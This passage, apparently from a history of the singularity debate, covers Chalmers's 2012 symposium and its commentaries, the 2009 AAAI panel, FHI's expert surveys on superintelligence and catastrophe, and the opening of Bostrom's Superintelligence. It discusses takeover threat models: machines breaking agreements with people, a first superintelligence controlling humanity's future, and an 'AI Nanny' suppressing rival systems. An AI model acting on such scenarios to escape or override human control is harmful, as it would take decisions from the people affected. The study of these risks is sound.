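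Chalmers answers that engineers can supply whatever is missing. They can put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate the body and culture as well as the brain, which would take more computing power. He gives the same answer to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who stressed understanding, and to the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who stressed culture. If intelligence requires understanding, for example, the argument is about machines with more and more understanding.

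This reply works on whether AI is possible, but it is weaker on speed. A machine that has to learn from the physical world can't learn faster than the world responds, however fast its processor runs. The AI systems that had passed the average person at programming and mathematics by 2026 are evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a body. They are weaker evidence against the claim about culture, since they learned largely from what people had written.

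Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as a brain before long. Chalmers replied that people would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they show that his argument relied heavily on "before long" meaning centuries.

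Bringsjord's objection came from the theory of computation. He argued that ordinary computers, which can do only what a Turing machine can do, cannot create a machine of a more powerful class. He also held that human minds belong to such a class, so ordinary AI could never equal them. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence within it. He also repeated his answer to Penrose, that engineers might use whatever special process brains use. The first reply is enough to defeat the objection, because Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of their class.

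### What evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom, who were both sympathetic to Chalmers's case, wrote the commentary that did most to change it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examined the argument that people should be able to create intelligence because evolution did so without foresight.

Interviewing only lottery winners can't show how hard it is to win, because all of them have won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. Statisticians would call this a selection effect. In an *observation* selection effect, the selection works on the observers themselves. For example, only intelligent beings can ask how easily intelligence evolves, and all of them live on planets where it evolved.

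Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, and most planets with life eventually produce it. In the second, it takes such extraordinary luck that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. If the second is true, the human brain gives engineers little reason for confidence that they can build an intelligent machine.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows all this learns she is in one of the first ten rooms, and wonders how the coin landed.

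According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group of people who might have been in her position. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only one person in a hundred is. The odds of heads to tails are therefore

(½ × 1) : (½ × 1/100) = 100 : 1

and she should be about 99% sure of heads. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence that many people exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so this exactly cancels the evidence from her room number:

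(½ × 10 × 1) : (½ × 1,000 × 1/100) = 1 : 1

These approaches give very different results for evolution. With self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, because all evolved civilisations would observe it under either hypothesis. With self-indication, the easy hypothesis becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, since it implies that many more beings like us exist. That would fully restore the evolutionary argument, but it would also require extreme confidence. Even if biologists found evidence making the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about nature with almost no observation of it.

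They therefore look for evidence that does not depend on self-indication. Observers are bound to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but nothing guarantees that other branches of the evolutionary tree did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It seems that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to memory, learning and tool use without extraordinary luck.

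This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems appeared only once, and the worm-like ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. The step from an elephant's abilities to a person's also happened only once. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves relatively easily, the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend. The animal evidence is consistent with all three. Shulman and Bostrom write that without self-indication, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways it could be hard. Awret reports them as concluding, less cautiously, that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like Earth.

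Even if evolving intelligence is easy, engineers might not be able to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what it would take to do so by brute force. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, with perhaps 10⁵ neurons each, and other animals bring the total to at most 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations to simulate one second of its activity. To run through a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would need about

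10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷

operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had lately taken 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so another century at that rate would add 15 zeros and still leave the machine a million times too slow. Depending on the model of the neuron, Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though the figures they list imply a lower limit nearer 10³⁴.

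Engineers could take shortcuts, since much of evolution's work went into things like immune systems and the process was never directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that these shortcuts might reduce the effort by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good basis for choosing, so this version of the argument depends on an unknown number. One could argue more loosely that a problem evolution could solve can't be too hard for clever people. But that requires a separate reason to believe that AI researchers are clever enough, and anyone with enough confidence in them would hardly need the evolutionary argument.

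Chalmers accepted most of this, conceding more than he did in response to any other commentary. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and agreed that octopuses are real evidence. But he decided to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role and to rely mainly on brain emulation to support his first premise.

### Whether intelligence can explode

McDermott objected that the mathematical induction behind the third premise fails if the gains shrink with each generation, because intelligence could then level off before reaching superintelligence. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case by requiring a minimum gain in every generation. His logic is right, but a definition can't ensure that real machines will meet the requirement, and McDermott had good reason to doubt that they would.

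McDermott also argued that no method of making AI can be extended without limit. He pointed out that breakthroughs in hardware are discontinuous and unpredictable, and he doubted that programming, learning or artificial evolution would do better. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. He expected more intelligent machines to find new methods for themselves after that.

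In *Theorem (informal statement)*, in a supplement to the commentary, McDermott (2012) asserted that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. If it were true, a computer could quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines keep improving until they are far more capable than people, so it doesn't need a method that works for ever.

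Chalmers offers a second argument in case machines do reach a limit soon after passing humans. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to think at least 158 million times as fast as a person while doing the work of hundreds. Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. If so, speed and numbers might produce something close to a singularity without much improvement in the quality of thought. The comparison is less persuasive for work that has to wait for physical results. The real project had to produce uranium and plutonium in factories, and faster thinking would not have sped up that production by the same factor.

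*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) is mainly about the difference between speed and intelligence. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, agreed with essentially everything Chalmers had written but thought Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. Hutter imagined a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world and asked who would notice an intelligence explosion there.

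Hutter argues that if a faster computer speeds up a whole virtual world equally, its inhabitants will notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings accelerate together. If they could watch the real world, they would only see people moving more and more slowly. People outside could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the inhabitants' activity might look like random noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen that no one inside or outside could observe. Outsiders would certainly notice an explosion in which the inhabitants kept turning more matter into computers, because people would have to compete with the machines for resources and would soon have nowhere to flee.

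Chalmers was more inclined to think that both sides would notice. A virtual world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, which its inhabitants could use as a clock. Better algorithms would also change how they thought as well as how fast. He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to see the whole process, and mentioned "sudden death" as one reason.

Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, it clearly would, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though no practical computer could work it out in full. Hutter and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it by a number between 0 and 1. Each agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments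 counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach it.

Progress towards such a limit can look like an explosion or not, depending on the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Someone could choose to measure it by

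1/(1 − I)

instead. The program then scores 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and its score becomes infinite as it reaches perfection. Nothing about the chess has changed. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, and on that scale nothing explodes.

Hutter still left open the possibility of an explosion. Among nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives. People may also be so far below the limit of intelligence that approaching it would look like an explosion to them. He doubted that humans are already close to that limit, but could not rule it out. Chalmers counted him as wholeheartedly for the singularity, yet his examples bear directly on the proportionality thesis and give sceptics a clearer objection than most of them raised themselves.

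Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator concentrated on that thesis. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander came close. According to Awret, he argued that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing gains in design ability. Chalmers's reply addresses a different claim of Aleksander's, that designing a mind better than one's own would require complete self-knowledge. A detailed attack on the thesis came only a decade later, from Thorstad.

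Two of the enthusiasts thought Chalmers was too timid. Frank Tipler, a physicist, argued that the laws of nature make a singularity inevitable. He claimed that the universe must end in a collapse, and that only intelligence could steer that collapse in a way that obeys physics. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to judge this argument but expected most physicists to reject several of its steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers to debate the subject less abstractly, because he thought his own "Gödel machines" already showed how to proceed. These are programs designed to rewrite themselves once they can prove that the change is useful. Chalmers noted that nobody had come close to building one, and advised caution about researchers who promote their own frameworks.

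That was good advice about Gödel machines. But Schmidhuber also reported that his group's neural networks had won a string of contests in image and handwriting recognition, using graphics chips about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. The passage is among the extracts readers posted under lukeprog (2012), *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, a LessWrong discussion. Neural networks trained and run on such chips turned out to matter far more to AI than anything else in the symposium.

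### Contracts, simulations and uploads

The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy were growing too, so superintelligence of a sort would eventually arrive without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive, but they would not surpass us by nearly as much as humans surpass mice.

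Hanson was also thinking of culture and economic growth, and held that what matters is what a whole society can work out. Chalmers says that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up this would require. Hanson had given one elsewhere, which Hutter summarises. The human economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump might make it double every month or even every week. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, but Chalmers's reply doesn't address them.

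Hanson's main proposal was to treat the conflict between people and machines as a familiar conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep their power and the young want to take it. Societies already manage this with laws and contracts, he argued, and people could make similar bargains with AI, paying it to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that the parties would be far less equal than parents and children, and mentioned the history of invaders and indigenous peoples. People might have nothing to offer that was worth more to the machines than breaking the agreement, and the machines might have no reason to respect human law. Hanson's bargain could still work if the machines shared enough human values, but then most of the safety would come from those values.

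Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything more intelligent and prevent them until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a safe system is harder to build than an ordinary one, so by the time anyone finished a nanny at one level of intelligence, someone else would probably have an unrestricted AI at the next.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz gave a more indirect argument that we are doomed. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created simulated people who greatly outnumber real ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would shut us down before we could produce a superintelligence that might threaten them. Awret adds that Prinz nevertheless thought we have nothing to worry about.

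Chalmers suspected that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once, "overnight, as it were", and look only at the statistics afterwards. Unwatched simulations would pose little danger to them, so they would have no reason to intervene. Neither he nor Prinz has any evidence about how such beings behave. Prinz also mentioned disease, weapons and environmental destruction, which are much better reasons to expect disaster. Chalmers could accept any of these, since he had already allowed for such defeaters.

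Three commentaries were about whether a person could survive being uploaded. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted it, partly because an uploaded person might stop existing in Australia and start existing in America without passing through the places between. Chalmers replied that a university can move this way by decree. Barry Dainton thought that people survive as long as their stream of consciousness, or the potential for it, continues. Susan Blackmore argued that nobody survives even from one day to the next in any deep sense, and found the thought liberating.

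### The disagreement with Dennett

Daniel Dennett was the best-known critic in the collection and had argued with Chalmers about consciousness since the 1990s. *Chalmers' Singularity* (2012), a blog notice of the first issue, used an extract from Dennett's piece to advertise the issue. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised Chalmers' article as clear, fair and impressively scholarly. But he called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime", because it distracts people from the internet, which he thought was already enslaving them.

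Chalmers replied that a subject can be worth studying even if another is more important. If there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, perhaps a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. This is a convincing answer to Dennett, and also to McDermott, who would have preferred more attention to environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. The request was also modest, since a hundred researchers would have made a small academic field, though far more people than were studying the subject in 2012.

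Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least track something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would matter to them.

Most of Dennett's commentary is about consciousness. In 2010 Chalmers had argued that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced by circuits would stay conscious. Dennett thought that anyone who accepts this should also accept that consciousness is nothing more than what the brain does. He offered seven explanations of why Chalmers refused, including faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers replied that the thought experiment shows only that brains and circuits are equal in this respect, so if it is mysterious why neurons produce experience, it is just as mysterious why circuits do. This answer is sound, so the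 two men's oldest disagreement has no bearing on whether machines will become superintelligent.

### What the symposium did for the subject

Hutter wrote that singularity ideas had taken decades to get from science fiction to popular magazines and "finally to attract the attention of serious philosophers". The symposium partly supports this. Most of their colleagues ignored the subject, but McDermott and Bringsjord published their reasons for rejecting it. Dennett's contribution is weaker evidence, because he seems to have taken part mainly to argue with Chalmers and might have done the same if Chalmers had written about something else.

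Scholars can comment on a subject without endorsing it, and an editor can invite their commentaries without judging that the subject deserves a place in philosophy. The contributors were also partly self-selected, since scholars who thought the singularity absurd could decline. An early list of people who had agreed to write included the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, but neither has a piece in the collection. We therefore can't infer what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed from Chalmers's count of fifteen favourable commentaries and ten sceptical ones.

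It is also unclear how strictly the journal reviewed the commentaries. Tipler's paper embarrassed several readers on LessWrong, who mostly wanted the subject to succeed. One called it terrible and asked whether the journal was really peer-reviewed. Another replied that special issues often get only light review because the editors invite the contributions, but did not know whether that had happened here. lukeprog recommended McDermott's corrected version of his commentary over the one the journal had printed. None of this affects the quality of the better papers, but appearing in the collection gave a paper less academic standing than being accepted by referees in competition with others.

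In 2011, before the symposium's first issue came out, a forum commenter wrote that it would help junior academics who were interested in these questions but "lack social permission to publish" on them. This is the impression of one person who clearly wanted the field to grow. It is plausible, because a young philosopher could now cite Chalmers and Dennett in the same journal and describe the work as a contribution to their debate. But the comment is not evidence that anyone had held back a paper or published one as a result. Another commenter predicted that most of the responses would be negative or dismissive, which by Chalmers's count was wrong.

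Imprint Academic combined the two issues in a book, *The Singularity*, in 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought the subject a much larger audience. Dennett had not changed his mind by then. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Dennett said that the singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend" and named Chalmers, alongside Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, as one of the "illustrious converts" who made it hard to dismiss. He meant this sarcastically, but it is useful testimony from an opponent that Chalmers's reputation had helped the idea. In March 2019, more than 1,200 people came to a hall in Brooklyn to hear the two philosophers discuss whether superintelligence is impossible, according to Brockman (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*

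## AI researchers take up or dismiss the question, 2008–2013

The AI researchers who commented on Chalmers's article spoke only for themselves, but an earlier panel on the long-term future of AI had come closer to giving the profession's collective opinion. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field.

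### The AAAI panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included the machine learning specialist Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind the driverless car Stanley. Nobody from FHI or the Singularity Institute was a member, but in its terms of reference AAAI cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, and asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

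The members formed three groups, which covered long-term outcomes and control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain that they chose the place partly for its symbolism, but they play down the parallel. The biologists had just gained the power to modify genes and had recently paused their research, whereas AI had progressed so gradually that its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

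The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and focusing on shorter-term problems. Other members raised several of these, including malicious software that learns about its victims, liability for a machine's mistakes, and robots that imitate feelings they do not have. But the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms.

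These recommendations don't fit together well. If researchers still had to work out what an intelligence explosion was, they had little basis for reassuring the public that it was unlikely. Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" but do not say what it was. They called their report interim, and AAAI's page on the panel lists no final version.

Experience may explain the panel's attitude better than any argument. AI researchers had earned a bad reputation for promising too much, and the field had gone through "AI winters" as a result. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, this made the profession much more cautious and led it to value rigorous results over predictions. The study of superintelligence consisted almost entirely of predictions, so researchers who had spent their careers overcoming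 the reputation left by the promises of the 1960s had good reason to avoid it.

The chairs and six panel members presented the findings on July 15, 2009, in a session scheduled for one hour at a main AI conference in Pasadena (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later, *The New York Times* covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded (AAAI, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*). The report also reached readers interested in the singularity when Springer reprinted it as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

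The panel gave superintelligence some academic standing, because 25 respected researchers had decided claims about it needed an answer. But the panel also gave other AI researchers an authoritative reason to ignore the subject.

### FHI turns to AI

By 2010, FHI was finishing its work on cognitive enhancement, and its members had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book.

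In 2011 FHI secured a second large grant from the Oxford Martin School, for a programme on the impacts of future technology. Sandberg puts the grant at £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, with another £225,000 from a private donor. The School's three-year grant was nearly as large as the £1.3 million it had earlier provided over about seven years. The new grant shows that an existing supporter was satisfied, which is weaker evidence of academic standing than a grant approved by sceptical referees would have been. The School was also funding research on future technology in general, and the programme's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs.

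FHI could now hire people to work on AI. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 as technical AI safety researchers, a role the institute had not had in its early years. Through the new programme, FHI also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher teaching in Thessaloniki, who was responsible for much of the success of its AI conferences.

The first of these, the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, was also FHI's first conference explicitly about AI. The organisers circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, a newly founded company that later became part of Google and one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

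In December 2012 FHI hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It then held its own conference, AGI Impacts, on the consequences of AGI. Of the 111 people who attended one or both, only seven came for AGI Impacts alone. Hosting the AGI conference thus gave FHI an audience of people who wanted to build such machines. Only a small minority of AI researchers were pursuing AGI directly, so this audience was not typical of the profession.

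Müller had also organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011, and FHI hosted the next one in Oxford in September 2013. Dennett took part, a year after he had called it imprudent to think about the singularity. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote. He soon became the best-known AI researcher to warn about superintelligence.

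### FHI's surveys of experts

FHI also used its conferences to find out what experts believed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

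FHI handed out a questionnaire at the Winter Intelligence Conference and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150.

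Respondents put most weight on extremely good and extremely bad consequences. Many individuals thought both extremes likely, so the result did not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. Answers did not differ significantly between fields, but with six philosophers and eight AI researchers, the survey could have detected only a very large difference. Sandberg and Bostrom called it an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

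Müller and Bostrom then attempted something more ambitious. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups:

- participants in Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, who were mostly theorists and often critical of large claims about AI
- participants in the two Oxford conferences of December 2012
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
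- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, to avoid terms that belonged to one camp, such as "singularity". This is an easier standard than the one in the 2011 survey. They asked respondents when such a machine would exist, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The table gives the main results from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The dates and superintelligence figures are medians, and the outcome figures are means.

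| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Good or extremely good outcome | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 41% | 18% |
| Oxford AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 53% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 61% | 6% |
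| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 52% | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed about when machines would match people but disagreed about what would happen next. The AGI researchers were far more confident than the most cited authors that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, and they thought existential catastrophe three times as likely. The combined results are closer to the AGI researchers' views because more than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller or FHI. The two groups that had not attended gave catastrophe an average probability of about 7%. Müller and Bostrom's summary that experts see a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome is accurate for their sample but misleading about the profession, since the figure among the most cited authors was 21%.

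Another answer shows that little of FHI's earlier work had reached the most cited authors. When asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did.

Self-selection may have distorted the results within each group as well. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many experts ignored it for the same reason, the sample left out the people who took superintelligence least seriously. The possible effect is large. Had all 71 of the most cited authors who stayed silent given catastrophe no chance at all, the average for the whole hundred would have been

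(29 × 8% + 71 × 0%) / 100 ≈ 2%

The same 71 could have moved the median date to "never". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Three then responded, and the two from the most cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, but three responses are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" out of their medians. On the question about a 90% chance, 28 respondents answered "never", so the reported date of 2075 is probably too early.

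The survey is therefore poor evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, and its stated aim was to gauge perceptions. It is better evidence that concern extended beyond people close to FHI. Even among the most cited authors, the 29 who replied put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8% on average, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would be built, although a few high answers could account for much of that average.

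### Later surveys

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the latest large survey with comparable questions and the third in a series that began in 2016. Their standard was much higher than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. In the 2022 survey the date was 2060, only one year different from the 2016 result.

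Such dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the same survey, the 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task that well could presumably do every job, so the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

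The 1,321 respondents who were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on how the question was put, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the sample was far larger and did not come from the organisers' own conferences. By contrast, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the danger gave a median of about 50% before hearing the speakers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though the question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime.

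In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' opinions.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another recent survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers said what worried them most about AI. Most did not name extinction. This is compatible with Grace's results, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

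The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts from spring 2026. Most of its experts expected more than half the panel to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The 2050 date may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than the general public but still underestimated how fast AI would advance.

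### The profession by 2013

Nearly all the contact between FHI and AI researchers up to 2013 took place at events that FHI hosted or Müller organised. Hassabis and Russell were important guests, but their attendance in Oxford did not put superintelligence on the programme of the main AI conferences. An hour-long session in Pasadena in 2009 was an exception, and the speakers were there to report their scepticism. Müller and Bostrom wrote that people in some circles ignored these issues or considered them science fiction.

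Müller edited the 2013 conference papers for a philosophy series. Papers on the risks of AGI filled a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, but he guest-edited that too. The pre-2014 part of Burden and colleagues' history of the field is mainly about Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's members responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences, which they had not done in the institute's first years.

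Some researchers did change their minds. Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel, called recent successes in AI "both exciting and somewhat concerning" in a signed comment on Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, he wrote that warnings about risk in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist to the panel. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, had started to work once they had enough data and computing power.

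By this account, AI researchers became more receptive because of results in their own laboratories, and FHI's arguments contributed little. But those arguments were available when researchers looked for a response. In his slides, Selman recommended "Friendly AI by design", using Yudkowsky's term but crediting the idea to Russell.

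## The argument of Superintelligence, 2014

Bostrom (2014) made the fullest case for concern in *Superintelligence*. He argued that machines may come to exceed people in general intelligence, and that the first one to do so might become powerful enough to decide everyone's future. Unless its makers took special care, it could easily have goals that left no room for human beings. He compared our position in such a world to that of gorillas today, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas.

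The book began as one chapter in 2009 and took about five years to write, because the dangers from self-improving machines raised far more questions than Bostrom had expected. An FHI study group on artificial general intelligence discussed the drafts, and Sandberg recalls that these discussions also led to separate papers. In the book, Bostrom thanks 60 people for extensive discussions. They include Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Hassabis and Russell, but also Dennett and Rees. The thanks don't imply agreement, but Bostrom had at least tried out his ideas on established sceptics.

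Bostrom had already set out the book's two central philosophical claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, where he thanked three anonymous referees. He also quoted part of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI, which Yudkowsky had first circulated on mailing lists. The referees had not assessed the rest of the book's argument, including how fast machines might improve and whether one of them could take control.

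### Paths to superintelligence and its forms

Bostrom considers five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Vinge had named most of these in 1993. Bostrom adds emulation, for which he could draw on FHI's roadmap, and goes into much more detail. For example, one table gives estimates of how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among a set of embryos.

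Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, in the way that people think better than other animals. A machine could gain the first form just by running on faster computers, and the second by running on more of them.

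In a note, Bostrom argues that a machine could in principle think at least a million times as fast as a brain, because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, equates this speed to about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it might take longer than the thinking.

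### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, as *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the chapter. He relates the speed to two quantities:

dI/dt = O / R

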